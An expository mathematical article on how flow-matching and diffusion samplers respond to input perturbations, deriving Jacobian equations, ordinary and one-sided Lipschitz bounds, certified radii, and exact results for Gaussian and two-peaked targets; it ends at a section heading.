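# Sensitivity of continuous normalizing flows and flow-matching models to input perturbations, and the derivative bounds that certify it

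## How a flow model turns noise into a sample, and what its derivatives measure

A flow-based generative model produces new images, sounds, molecules or robot movements by moving random numbers along a path until they resemble its training data. It starts with noise, a list of numbers, one for each pixel value or joint angle, each drawn from a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A neural network gives a direction and speed for every position and time, and the program moves the numbers accordingly from t = 0 to t = 1. The program adds no further randomness, so the finished sample is a function of the starting noise, and we can ask how far the sample moves when the noise changes slightly.

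When software reconstructs a sharp portrait from a degraded photograph, a slight change to the photograph can alter the features enough to change the person's apparent identity, as *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag et al., 2026) points out. The usual quality scores do not detect this because they evaluate the pictures without measuring how they change with the input. The mathematics needed to study that response is the theory of how solutions of a differential equation depend on their starting points, and it mostly predates neural networks.

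### The velocity field and the sampling map

Write x(t) for the position at time t and v(x,t) for the velocity field, the function that gives direction and speed. The path solves the ordinary differential equation

dx/dt = v(x,t), x(0) = x₀,

and the sampling map T sends the starting noise x₀ to the finished sample x(1). When a neural network supplies v, the model is a continuous normalizing flow. Lipman, Chen and colleagues, in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues.

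Two paths of such an equation never meet, provided that v does not change too abruptly from place to place. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) shows that no flow on the number line can therefore swap −1 and +1, since their paths would have to cross. Because paths never meet, each finished sample comes from exactly one starting noise, which can be recovered by solving the equation backwards from t = 1. The inverse map also gives the probability density of any sample. Early continuous flows were trained by maximising this density on the training data, which required solving the differential equation again at every training step.

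Flow matching, which three groups arrived at independently in 2022 and 2023, removes that price. One draws a noise vector x₀, a training example x₁ and a random time t, and mixes the two vectors along a straight line:

xₜ = (1−t)x₀ + t x₁.

The velocity along this line is the constant x₁ − x₀. The network w receives only xₜ and t, and training adjusts it to predict that velocity by minimising the regression loss

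E‖w(xₜ,t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

Many lines from different pairs pass through the same point at the same time, so no single answer can fit them all. Under squared error the best answer is their average,

v(x,t) = E[x₁ − x₀ | xₜ = x].

To see why, write x₁ − x₀ as v(xₜ,t) plus a remainder whose average at each fixed xₜ is zero. The cross term vanishes when we expand the square, so the loss equals E‖w − v‖² plus a constant that does not depend on the network. Regression on individual lines therefore has the same gradient as regression on v itself, which can't be done directly because v is an average over the unknown data distribution. Lipman and colleagues proved this. They also proved that points that start as Gaussian noise and follow v have the same distribution as xₜ at every time t, so they end up distributed as the data. The paths of v do not cross, although the straight lines can. (Lipman and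 colleagues used lines that end in a very narrow Gaussian around x₁, and the formula above is the zero-width case.)

The average v is the exact field, and the trained network is the learned field. They differ by the error that remains after training, which matters when someone wants a guarantee for a deployed model.

Suppose the data are single numbers whose distribution has two equal peaks, at −1 and +1, each with standard deviation 0.5. By symmetry v(0,t) = 0 at all times, so noise that starts at 0 stays there. No other path can cross this one, so negative noise ends at a negative value and positive noise at a positive value. Few samples should land between the peaks, so the map has to pull neighbouring starting points near zero apart.

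Diffusion models, the older relatives of flow matching, fit the same description. They learn to undo a process that gradually buries data in noise, and the common way to sample from them adds fresh random numbers at every step. But there is also a deterministic sampler, the probability-flow ordinary differential equation, which reproduces the same distribution at each time. Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, writes it with the path xₜ = t x₁ + √(1−t²) x₀ and the field

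v(x,t) = (x + ∇log pₜ(x))/t,

where pₜ is the density of xₜ. The gradient ∇log pₜ, known as the score, is the quantity that a diffusion network learns. What follows about T applies equally to a diffusion model that samples in this way.

### Three places where a perturbation can enter

The simplest input to perturb is the starting noise. The relevant derivative is the Jacobian J = ∂T/∂x₀, a square matrix that maps a tiny sphere of starting points to a tiny ellipsoid of samples. The singular values of J are the ellipsoid's half-axes divided by the sphere's radius. The largest, the operator norm ‖J‖, is the greatest local stretching. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) compares perturbations of the starting noise in random directions and along the leading singular directions of the sampling map, using a model of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Perturbations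 along the leading singular directions produced visible, structured changes in the images, unlike those in random directions.

Most deployed models also take a conditioning input c, such as a prompt encoded as a vector, a damaged image or a robot's camera view. The field becomes v(x,t;c) and the sampling map T(x₀;c). The derivative S = ∂T/∂c measures sensitivity to this input. The starting noise is held fixed, because changing it would mix the ordinary variety of the model's samples into the measurement. *Ground Your Steps* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, that turn noise into a short block of robot actions, with camera images and a written instruction conditioning the field. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) treats a shifted camera as a perturbation of c and adds a training penalty for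 disagreement between the velocities predicted from different views.

A flow model can take an input image either as part of its starting point or as conditioning. Hotegni and colleagues study both arrangements for face restoration. In Flow-from-Y, the flow starts from the damaged photograph plus some noise, so a change to the photograph shifts the starting point, and J measures the effect on the output. In the other arrangement, the flow starts from pure noise and the photograph conditions the field throughout, so S measures the effect.

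The remaining input is a data point, which T⁻¹ maps to its noise, or latent code. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) uses invertible flows in this way to perturb an image's latent code. The derivative of the inverse is J⁻¹. If a small change δ in the noise changes the sample by w = Jδ, then ‖δ‖/‖w‖ is largest in the direction that J shrinks most, where it equals 1/σ_min, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of J. If the sampling map shrinks small errors in some direction by a factor of a thousand, its inverse magnifies the corresponding errors in the sample by the same factor.

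*The Geometry of Memorization* (Wang, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which J has singular values 0.01 and 100. The forward map stretches one direction a hundredfold, and by the rule just derived, the inverse stretches the other direction a hundredfold. The determinant of J, which enters the density formula, is exactly 1, so it does not reflect either stretch.

### The equations for the two derivatives

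Both derivatives obey differential equations that one can solve alongside the path. Let J(t) = ∂x(t)/∂x₀ be the derivative of the position at time t. Differentiating both sides of dx/dt = v(x,t) with respect to x₀, and applying the chain rule on the right, gives

dJ/dt = ∇v(x(t),t)·J, J(0) = I.

Here ∇v is the matrix of derivatives of the field with respect to position, and the initial value is the identity matrix I because nothing has moved at time 0. The solution at t = 1 is J, the Jacobian of the sampling map T, so T(x₀+δ) = T(x₀) + Jδ up to an error of order ‖δ‖². In one dimension, J is the exponential of the time integral of ∂v/∂x along the path. This formula generally fails in higher dimensions because the matrices ∇v at different times need not commute.

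For flow matching ∇v has a telling form. Since x₁ − x₀ = (x₁ − xₜ)/(1−t) on the straight line, the exact field is v(x,t) = (D(x,t) − x)/(1−t), where D is the average of x₁ given xₜ = x: the best guess at the finished sample. Hence

∇v = (∇D − I)/(1−t).

The term −I/(1−t) contracts all directions equally, while ∇D expands the directions in which the guess depends on the current position. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) derives the same split for a general family of paths and uses it to explain why the output is more sensitive to some directions in the noise than to others. At t = 0 the position carries no information about x₁, so ∇D = 0 and ∇v = −I, which means that every exact flow of this type begins by contracting, whatever its data.

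For conditioning, one differentiates dx/dt = v(x,t;c) with respect to c. The field now depends on c directly and also through x, which gives two terms:

dS/dt = ∇v·S + ∂v/∂c, S(0) = 0.

S starts at zero because the initial noise does not depend on c. At each moment, the direct term ∂v/∂c adds a new disturbance, which the rest of the flow stretches or shrinks like any other displacement. S(1) is therefore the integral over t of J(1)J(t)⁻¹ ∂v/∂c. S can be large even when the field is barely sensitive to the prompt at any one moment, if the flow amplifies early disturbances later.

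The equation holds for any parameter of the field. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, Scarvelis and Solomon (2025) let the parameter be the weight of added training examples. They use the equation to predict how a given image would change if the training set changed. Their predictions correlated with the changes they saw after retraining and fine-tuning.

### Two bounds from one argument

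Solving these equations gives the sensitivity at one input. To describe the sensitivity for all inputs, we compare two complete paths x(t) and y(t) through the same field. Let r(t) be the distance between them.

The field has ordinary Lipschitz constant L(t) if ‖v(x,t) − v(y,t)‖ ≤ L(t)‖x − y‖ for every pair of points. The distance r cannot grow faster than the length of the difference of the two velocities, so dr/dt ≤ L(t)r. Dividing by r and integrating yields

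‖T(x₀) − T(y₀)‖ ≤ exp(∫₀¹ L(t)dt) ‖x₀ − y₀‖.

This is called the Grönwall bound, after Grönwall's inequality. Replacing L(t) with a constant ρ makes the factor e^ρ, and Hotegni and colleagues prove the bound in this form for Flow-from-Y.

It wastes information, however. Two points can move very differently without separating, and only the part of the relative velocity that lies along the line between them changes their distance. The one-sided Lipschitz constant λ(t) measures that part alone. It is the smallest number for which

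⟨v(x,t) − v(y,t), x − y⟩ ≤ λ(t)‖x − y‖²

holds for all pairs, where the brackets denote the inner product. The derivative of r² is twice the inner product of the displacement and the relative velocity, hence at most 2λ(t)r², and integration gives

‖T(x₀) − T(y₀)‖ ≤ exp(∫₀¹ λ(t)dt) ‖x₀ − y₀‖.

For a differentiable field, λ(t) is the largest eigenvalue, over all positions, of (∇v + ∇vᵀ)/2, the symmetric part of ∇v. Control theorists call this quantity a logarithmic norm, and *Contractivity of the Method of Successive Approximations for Optimal Control* (2022) uses it to define the one-sided constant. λ(t) never exceeds L(t) and can be negative.

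How much the one-sided constant improves the bound depends on the field. Hotegni and colleagues note that the factor e^ρ cannot be improved for the worst field with Lipschitz constant ρ, but a particular field may amplify distances far less. For positive ρ, the fields v = ρx and v = −ρx both have Lipschitz constant ρ and therefore the same bound e^ρ, but the first multiplies distances by e^ρ and the second by e^−ρ. The one-sided bound is exact for both. A field that rotates the plane once around the origin in unit time has Lipschitz constant 2π, which gives a bound of about 535, although the rotation leaves all distances unchanged. Its one-sided constant is zero, which gives the exact factor of 1.

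For generative flows, the one-sided constant can give a usable bound when the ordinary constant does not. In the extreme case where all the data lie at a single point m, the exact field is v = (m − x)/(1−t), and its ordinary constant is 1/(1−t). If the flow is stopped at t = 0.999, the ordinary bound allows stretching by a factor of 1000, and this bound grows without limit as the stopping time approaches 1. The one-sided bound at t = 0.999 is a factor of 0.001, which is the true value. Stéphanovitch shows that, for a broad class of less extreme distributions, the ordinary constant may grow like 1/(1−t), a rate that in general cannot be improved, while the integral of the one-sided constant stays below a number that does not depend on the dimension of the data.

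Yang and colleagues call the late stretch in which the field becomes very sensitive to position a Lipschitz window, and they suspect that it amplifies small errors in robot actions. Whether it does so in a particular policy depends on the sign of the largest eigenvalue there, since a very sensitive field can also be strongly contracting and shrink errors.

The one-sided bound can be loose because it uses the worst position at every moment, though no single path need visit all those positions. It also applies to the exact solution of the differential equation, whereas a computer takes finitely many steps. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) explains that the theory for discrete steps uses ordinary Lipschitz constants. For example, a step of length h in the field v = −ρx multiplies distances by |1 − hρ|, which exceeds 1 when hρ > 2. GR00T N1.7 takes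 four steps by default, so with equal steps of length 1/4, a contraction rate ρ above 8 would make distances grow.

The same argument covers conditioning. If the field has Lipschitz constant ρ in its position and ρ_c in its conditioning, the distance between two runs with the same noise and different conditioning satisfies dr/dt ≤ ρr + ρ_c‖c − c′‖. Since r starts at zero, Hotegni and colleagues obtain

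‖T(x₀;c) − T(x₀;c′)‖ ≤ (ρ_c/ρ)(e^ρ − 1)‖c − c′‖.

The one-sided constant λ can replace ρ here too. For v = −2x + c, using ρ gives 3.19, and using λ gives 0.43, which is again the exact answer. The constant ρ_c has no one-sided counterpart, because c and x belong to different spaces, so the change in v cannot be measured along the change in c. ρ_c is also different from the sensitivity of the whole model. *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025), which relies on such constants for robot control, makes this distinction explicitly.

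### Samplers that add noise

The stochastic sampler of a diffusion model follows dx = a(x,t)dt + b(t)dW, where dW stands for the new random numbers drawn at each instant. Two runs with different random numbers end far apart even from the same starting point, so the distance between them is a poor measure of sensitivity. If both runs use the same random numbers, the term b(t)dW cancels on subtraction, leaving only the deterministic difference a(x,t) − a(y,t). The one-sided argument then applies with a in place of v. The cancellation requires b to be independent of position, as it is in standard diffusion samplers. Scarvelis and Solomon rely on the corresponding fact for derivatives, which is that the sensitivity equation has the same form as for the deterministic sampler when the random numbers are fixed.

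The constant does not carry over to the stochastic sampler, which needs the drift a = v + ½b²∇log pₜ to reproduce the same distributions, because the added term changes λ. This term contributes contraction near a single peak, where log pₜ curves downward, and expansion in the valley of the two-peaked example once the peaks have separated, where log pₜ curves upward. A deterministic and a stochastic sampler of the same diffusion model can therefore produce images with the same distribution but respond differently to a changed input.

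### From a bound to a certificate

If K is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of T, then changing the input by δ changes the output by at most K‖δ‖. If a user tolerates an output change of η, any input change smaller than η/K stays within that tolerance. We call η/K a certified radius, and the proof of this guarantee a certificate. The same argument applies to changes in the conditioning c, using the Lipschitz constant of T in c, and to the inverse, using the Lipschitz constant of T⁻¹.

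A certified radius is useful only if K is not too large, and the Grönwall bound on K grows exponentially with the integral of the field's constant. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and its starting noise has a length of about 55. A tolerance of 0.1 per coordinate gives η of about 5.5. With K = 10, the certified radius is 0.55, or one per cent of the length of the noise. If instead the integral is 10, then K = e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the radius falls to 0.00025, which is still valid but too small to be of practical use.

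The Jacobian at one input gives no certificate by itself. It describes the limit of very small changes around that input, while K has to hold everywhere. The two meet in the identity

T(y₀) − T(x₀) = ∫₀¹ J(x₀ + s(y₀ − x₀))(y₀ − x₀) ds,

which adds up the local stretching along the segment between two inputs and shows that K is the largest value of ‖J‖ over all inputs. In the two-peaked example J is modest for a start well to the right of zero, and that number contains no warning of the steep stretch near the valley. A larger push to the left runs into it. To extend a local measurement to a stated distance one needs a limit on how fast J changes, which is what second derivatives supply.

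Experimenters can directly estimate a quantity that lies between the sensitivity at a single input and the worst case. Hotegni and colleagues define the finite-radius gain as the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change, with randomness fixed, and then take the largest such ratio over all changes up to a given radius. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) maps the ratio itself, without taking the maximum, for small changes in the starting point and uses colour to mark the unstable regions. An attack that searches for bad perturbations gives a lower estimate of the largest ratio, since a better search might find a larger one, while a Lipschitz bound gives an upper estimate. When the two estimates are far apart, either the attack is weak or the bound is loose, and the estimates alone aren't enough to tell which.

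## Cases where the sampling map can be calculated exactly

Solving the equation for J requires the velocity along a path, and we usually have to compute the path numerically. For Gaussian data and for a one-dimensional distribution with two equal peaks, we can do the whole calculation by hand. These results are for the exact field and let us compare the two Grönwall bounds with the true stretching.

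### One Gaussian

Let the noise x₀ be a standard Gaussian number and let the data follow N(0, s²), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. On the straight-line path, the variance of xₜ is

σₜ² = (1−t)² + t²s².

The exact field is the average of x₁ − x₀ given xₜ = x. For jointly Gaussian numbers with mean zero, this average is a linear regression: the covariance of x₁ − x₀ with xₜ, divided by the variance of xₜ, times x. The covariance is ts² − (1−t), so

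v(x,t) = a(t)x, with a(t) = (ts² − (1−t)) / ((1−t)² + t²s²).

The numerator is half the time derivative of the denominator, so a(t) is the derivative of log σₜ. Since σ₀ = 1, the solution of dx/dt = a(t)x is x(t) = σₜx₀. At t = 1 this gives T(x₀) = s x₀, and the Jacobian is s at every starting point. *Explicit Flow Matching* (2024) solves the more general case where the noise has standard deviation σ₀ and the data σ₁, and the factor becomes σ₁/σ₀.

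Now compare the bounds. The derivative of the field is a(t) at every position, so the one-sided constant λ(t) is a(t) too. Its integral is log s, and the one-sided bound is exactly s. The ordinary constant is |a(t)|, which treats shrinking as if it were growth. The rate a(t) is negative until t = 1/(1+s²), when σₜ reaches its smallest value, s/√(1+s²), and positive afterwards. The ordinary bound therefore multiplies the reciprocal of the shrinkage, √(1+s²)/s, by the later growth, √(1+s²), and gives

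(1+s²)/s.

At s = 0.1, the flow multiplies every error by 0.1, while the ordinary bound guarantees only that the factor is at most 10.1.

The ordinary bound is loose even when the flow returns every point to where it started. Mena, Kuchibhotla and Wasserman (2025), in *Statistical Properties of Rectified Flow*, point out that if the data have the same Gaussian distribution as the noise, the sampling map is the identity but the paths are not constant. The midpoint of a line between a noise sample and an independent data sample is their average, and these averages are less spread out than the samples. The flow therefore moves every point inwards to 0.71 of its starting distance from zero, then back out. The sampling map scales input perturbations by a factor of 1, but the ordinary bound is 2.

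The path affects this detour but not the end point. *Correcting CondOT* (Levy and Elad, 2026) derives the field for general schedules, in which xₜ = αₜx₁ + βₜx₀. The rate along each direction is again the derivative of the logarithm of the standard deviation. The integral of this rate depends only on the standard deviations at the start and end, so the one-sided bound equals s for every schedule, but the ordinary bound changes with the schedule. On the diffusion path, where βₜ = √(1−t²) and αₜ = t, the variance 1 − t²(1−s²) falls steadily when s is below 1, and the ordinary bound is 1/s. This bound is 10 instead of 10.1 at s = 0.1, and it is exact at s = 1. *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* (2024) solves the diffusion model's deterministic sampler for Gaussian data and also finds a linear map that rescales by a ratio of standard deviations.

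A numerical solver that takes finite steps has a slightly different Jacobian from that of the exact map. Levy and Elad calculate it for the midpoint method, which uses the velocity at a predicted halfway position for each full step. On the straight-line path with many equal steps, the computed factor is a little smaller than s. For s = 0.1 and a hundred steps, their leading error term is about one part in 80,000.

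### A Gaussian in many dimensions

Suppose the data are vectors with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The exact field is then

v(x,t) = μ + [tΣ − (1−t)I][(1−t)²I + t²Σ]⁻¹(x − tμ).

The matrix in front of x − tμ changes with time, but its principal directions are always those of Σ. The flow therefore splits into one scalar equation for each principal direction of the data (*AREX*, 2026). Between any two times, it rescales each direction by the ratio of the standard deviations along that direction at those times. *AREX* uses this exact solution as one part of a fast sampler for non-Gaussian data.

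Each scalar equation is the one we have just solved, so the sampling map is

T(x₀) = μ + Σ^{1/2}x₀,

and J = Σ^{1/2}. The singular values of J are the standard deviations of the data along the principal directions. A push in the noise therefore has its greatest effect along the direction in which the data vary most. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that, with standard Gaussian noise, this map is also the optimal transport map, the one that moves points by the least mean squared distance. Mena and colleagues show that the agreement generally breaks down when the noise has a covariance of its own whose principal directions differ from those of the data.

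The one-sided bound remains exact here. The derivative of a(t) with respect to s² is t(1−t)/σₜ⁴, which is never negative, so the direction with the largest standard deviation has the largest rate at every t. The one-sided constant is therefore always the rate in that direction, and the bound equals the largest standard deviation.

The thinnest direction determines the ordinary constant for most of the flow, because contraction is fastest there. If the data have standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the map stretches distances by a factor of at most 1, but the ordinary bound is about 100. Making the thin direction thinner increases the bound without limit but does not make the map more sensitive. Thin directions are common in image data because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

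### Two peaks on a line

Now let the data have two equal peaks at −m and +m, each a Gaussian with standard deviation s. The paths cannot cross, so the map preserves order: the fraction of noise below x₀ equals the fraction of samples below T(x₀). Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution of the noise and F for that of the data, we have F(T(x₀)) = Φ(x₀), or

T = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ.

*Point interpolation and distributional universality in flow-based generative models* (2026) calls this matching of quantiles the canonical transport map in one dimension. It lets us find T without solving the differential equation. Differentiating F(T(x₀)) = Φ(x₀) gives

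T′(x₀) = φ(x₀)/p(T(x₀)),

where φ is the density of the noise and p is the density of the data. Where noise is plentiful and data are scarce, the map has to spread a little noise over a long interval, and the derivative is large.

This happens midway between the peaks. By symmetry T(0) = 0, and the data density there is exp(−m²/(2s²))/(s√(2π)), while the noise density is 1/√(2π). Their ratio is

T′(0) = s·exp(m²/(2s²)).

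For the running example, with m = 1 and s = 0.5, this is 3.69. The table lists the derivative at four samples, both for this example and for peaks half as wide.

| Sample | Noise that produces it, s = 0.5 | Derivative, s = 0.5 | Noise that produces it, s = 0.25 | Derivative, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (valley) | 0 | 3.69 | 0 | 745 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 0.029 | 3.69 |
| 1 (centre of a peak) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
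| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.61 | 2.28 | 0.28 |

Halving the width of the peaks multiplies the derivative at zero by about 200. It also halves the derivative at the centre of a peak, because the flow compresses the noise more strongly into the narrower Gaussian there.

The map is steep only over a very small range of noise values. For s = 0.25, the derivative falls to half its maximum about 0.00015 on either side of zero, and only about one random start in eight thousand falls inside that range. Someone who measured the derivative at a thousand random starts would probably find no value near 745 and could easily conclude that the map has no steep stretch.

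### Why the one-sided bound is exact for two peaks

The quantile formula gives the derivative at each start, but it does not show how the derivative builds up over time. For that we need the field. Given that x₁ comes from the peak at +m or −m, xₜ is Gaussian with mean ±tm and variance σₜ². Averaging the two corresponding velocities, weighted by the probability of each peak given xₜ = x, gives

v(x,t) = a(t)x + [m(1−t)/σₜ²]·tanh(tmx/σₜ²).

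The first term is the single-Gaussian field. The second pushes a point towards the peak that it more probably belongs to. The derivative with respect to x is

∂v/∂x = a(t) + [m²t(1−t)/σₜ⁴]·sech²(tmx/σₜ²).

The function sech² has its maximum, 1, at zero and falls off on both sides, so at every time the field separates points fastest at x = 0. Setting x = 0 therefore gives the one-sided constant,

λ(t) = a(t) + m²t(1−t)/σₜ⁴.

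We already know that a(t) integrates to log s. For the other term, the quotient rule shows that t(1−t)/σₜ⁴ is the time derivative of t²/(2σₜ²), which is 0 at t = 0 and 1/(2s²) at t = 1. Hence

∫₀¹ t(1−t)/((1−t)²+t²s²)² dt = 1/(2s²),

and the one-sided Grönwall bound is exp(log s + m²/(2s²)) = s·exp(m²/(2s²)). This is exactly T′(0).

The bound is exact because nearby paths always separate fastest at 0, and noise that starts at 0 stays there, so its path has the maximum separation rate at every moment. The bound holds for all starting points, so T′(0) is also the Lipschitz constant of the whole map. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that every Lipschitz map from standard Gaussian noise to this target has a Lipschitz constant of at least s·exp(m²/(2s²)). This equals T′(0), so no other construction could achieve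 a smaller constant.

Stopping the integral at time t gives the stretching near zero up to then, σₜ·exp(m²t²/(2σₜ²)). In the running example, two paths on either side of zero first move closer together, and halfway through, the distance between them is 0.83 times its starting value. It grows to 1.80 times the starting value at t = 0.75 and 3.69 times at the end, so most of the separation happens in the second half.

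The ordinary bound is larger. Far from zero, the second term of the derivative vanishes and the field contracts at the rate |a(t)|. This rate exceeds the separation rate at zero until about t = 0.49, so the ordinary constant uses |a(t)| up to that time and the separation rate at zero afterwards. The next table includes the Gaussian examples for comparison.

| Target | Largest stretching | One-sided bound | Ordinary bound |
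|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, s = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| One Gaussian, s = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gaussian in the plane, 1 and 0.01 | 1 | 1 | about 100 |
| Two peaks, s = 0.5 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 7.9 |
| Two peaks, s = 0.25 | 745 | 745 | about 1,750 |

For a target distribution with two peaks, the ordinary bound is only a little more than twice the sampling map's true sensitivity, because most of the integral now comes from trajectories that actually move apart.

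### The price of using the worst point everywhere

Even an exact bound on the Lipschitz constant can poorly describe the sensitivity at a typical starting point. With s = 0.25, the noise value 0.67 produces a sample at the centre of the right-hand peak. If the output may change by at most 0.1, the certificate from K = 745 covers input changes up to 0.1/745, or 0.00013. The quantile formula shows that the noise can move by 0.23 in either direction before the sample moves by 0.1, so the certified range is about 1,700 times smaller than necessary.

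With the wider peaks (s = 0.5), the certified radius is 0.027 and the true radius is 0.12. Narrowing the peaks therefore makes the certified radius far smaller, even though the sample becomes more stable. A better certificate for this starting point would have to take into account that the valley is some distance away.

If the worst position moves with time, the one-sided bound can fail even as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Mena and colleagues give the formula for a flow that carries uniform noise on the interval from 0 to 1 to data with the same uniform distribution. For t below 1/2, the field near the ends of the interval has slope

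(1−2t)/(2t(1−t)),

which behaves like 1/(2t) at early times. The integral of 1/(2t) from 0 is infinite, so the one-sided bound is infinite and so is the ordinary one.

Yet the sampling map is the identity. Swapping noise and data shows that v(x,1−t) = −v(x,t), so every path reverses in the second half and ends where it began. The region near the left end where paths separate quickly is x ≤ t, which has zero width at t = 0. A path from 0.1 enters it only at t = 1/6, when the slope has fallen to 2.4. The bound still includes the enormous slopes from earlier times, when the path was outside this region. The noise here is not Gaussian, so the example does not contradict bounds proved for Gaussian noise, but it does show that a map can be stable even when its Grönwall bound is infinite.

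The solver also affects sensitivity. Suppose a program follows the exact field of the running example with four equal Euler steps, each moving in a straight line at the velocity found at its start. Near zero, the steps multiply distances by 0.75, 0.84, 1.34 and 2.06, for a total factor of 1.74, compared with 3.69 for the exact flow. The program's map is therefore less sensitive at the valley than the flow it approximates, but it is also inaccurate there. By the formula for T′, the density of its samples at zero is 0.23, about twice the correct 0.11.

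### Mixtures in many dimensions

Most data sets have more than two clusters and more than one coordinate. Rezvan, Gille and colleagues (2026), in *Causality–Δ*, derive the field and its Jacobian for a target that is a mixture of any number of Gaussian components. Give component k the weight πₖ, the centre μₖ and the covariance Σₖ, and keep the noise standard Gaussian. Within component k, xₜ is Gaussian with mean tμₖ and covariance

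Sₖ = (1−t)²I + t²Σₖ,

and the velocity is the single-Gaussian one,

vₖ(x,t) = μₖ + Aₖ(x − tμₖ), with Aₖ = (tΣₖ − (1−t)I)Sₖ⁻¹.

Let γₖ(x,t) be the probability that a point found at x at time t belongs to component k. Bayes' rule gives it as πₖ times the density of component k at x, divided by the sum of these products over all components. The exact field is the weighted average v = Σₖ γₖvₖ, and the product rule gives its Jacobian,

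∇v = Σₖ γₖAₖ + Σₖ vₖ(∇γₖ)ᵀ.

The first sum blends the linear maps of the separate Gaussians. The second comes from the change in the weights, whose gradient is

∇γₖ = γₖ[Sₖ⁻¹(tμₖ − x) − Σⱼ γⱼSⱼ⁻¹(tμⱼ − x)].

Where one component has nearly all the probability, its weight is close to 1, the gradients of all the weights are close to 0, and the field is nearly linear. In the transitions between components, the weights change quickly and the field bends strongly. Rezvan and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the formula. In their three-component example, the linear map of a single component differed most from the full Jacobian around the middle of the flow.

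The formula is easier to read when every component has the same covariance s²I. It then reduces to

∇v = a(t)I + [t(1−t)/σₜ⁴]·C(x,t),

where C is the covariance matrix of the centres μₖ under the weights γₖ. C measures how uncertain it is which cluster a point is heading for. It is zero where the answer is clear, and for two peaks on a line it is m²·sech²(tmx/σₜ²), as before.

The same uncertainty appears for any target. Liu, Olszewski and Xu (2026), in *Potential Flow, Stress, and Straightness in Flow Matching*, use a general identity that links ∇v to the remaining uncertainty in the velocity x₁ − x₀ given the current position. In terms of the posterior covariance, which is the remaining uncertainty about the final sample x₁ given xₜ = x, the identity for standard Gaussian noise reads

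∇v = [t·Cov(x₁ | xₜ = x)/(1−t)² − I]/(1−t).

The right-hand side is a symmetric matrix, so an exact field of this kind has no local rotation. Its ordinary Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of ∇v, and its one-sided Lipschitz constant is the largest signed eigenvalue, so the two differ only because of contraction. The Jacobian of a learned field need not be symmetric, and rotation can then widen the gap between the two constants.

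We can write down the sampling map in any number of dimensions for two Gaussian components with equal weights and the same covariance s²I. If the centres are at ±m on the first axis, the posterior weights of the components depend only on the first coordinate. That coordinate therefore follows the one-dimensional two-component flow, and every other coordinate follows the single-Gaussian flow. The Jacobian is diagonal. Its first entry is T′, the derivative of the one-dimensional map, and the rest are s. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, the largest stretching is 3.69 whether the data have two coordinates or 3,072.

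Mena and colleagues note that for general mixtures the field has a closed form but the map does not. One has to compute J numerically along each path. The principal directions of ∇v usually change with time, so the field may stretch a direction at one moment and shrink it later. The closed-form field is still useful as a test case because it separates the sensitivity of the exact flow from the errors of a trained network.

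Liu and colleagues use Gaussian-mixture targets in this way to study numerical error. They build two-dimensional targets with known exact fields and compare Euler's method with a much more accurate solver from the same starting points. A small fraction of the starting points accounts for much of the squared error, especially when the pairing of noise with data makes the paths nearly straight. With that pairing, starting points whose paths reach higher peak stretching rates also tend to have a larger leading error term. The few starting points with large errors barely affect the median error.

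## Theorems that bound the first derivative of the sampling map

The sampling map has no known explicit formula for most targets, so a bound on its stretching has to come from a theorem. Such a theorem gives a constant K such that ‖J‖ ≤ K at every starting point, under assumptions about the shape of the data distribution. The theorems below apply to the exact velocity field, and nearly all of them use the identity that links ∇v to the posterior covariance.

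Most of these theorems come from probability theory and were not meant for generative models. Probabilists wanted a bound K on the derivative of T so that they could transfer known facts about Gaussian noise to other distributions. One such fact, the Poincaré inequality, is that the variance of f(x₀) is at most the mean of ‖∇f(x₀)‖². If we apply it to f(T(x₀)), the chain rule contributes a factor of at most K², so the data satisfy the same inequality with the right-hand side multiplied by K².

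### The posterior covariance formula

Let the data have density p. Once we fix x₁ = y, the point xₜ is Gaussian with mean ty and covariance (1−t)²I. By Bayes' rule, the density of x₁ at y, given xₜ = x, is a constant times

p(y)·exp(−‖x − ty‖²/(2(1−t)²)).

When we expand the square, the only factor that involves both x and y is exp(κ⟨x,y⟩), with κ = t/(1−t)². The best guess D(x,t) is therefore the integral of y·exp(κ⟨x,y⟩)g(y) divided by the integral of exp(κ⟨x,y⟩)g(y), where g collects the factors that do not contain x. Differentiating with respect to x brings down a factor κy, and the quotient rule gives

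∇D = κ(E[x₁x₁ᵀ] − E[x₁]E[x₁]ᵀ) = κ·Cov(x₁ | xₜ = x).

We put this into ∇v = (∇D − I)/(1−t) and recover the identity quoted in the previous section,

∇v = t/(1−t)³·Cov(x₁ | xₜ = x) − I/(1−t).

The flow separates neighbouring points in directions where the variance of the finished sample, given the current position, exceeds (1−t)²/t, and draws them together in all other directions.

Suppose now that no direction has posterior variance above c(t), whatever the position. Then the one-sided constant satisfies

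λ(t) ≤ t·c(t)/(1−t)³ − 1/(1−t),

and the exponential of its integral bounds the Lipschitz constant of T. The integral becomes simpler in the variable u = t/(1−t), the ratio of signal to noise in xₜ, which runs from 0 to infinity. Since du = dt/(1−t)², we get

log Lip(T) ≤ ∫₀^∞ [u·c − 1/(1+u)] du.

What remains is to find c, and that is where the assumptions on the data enter.

### Single-peaked targets

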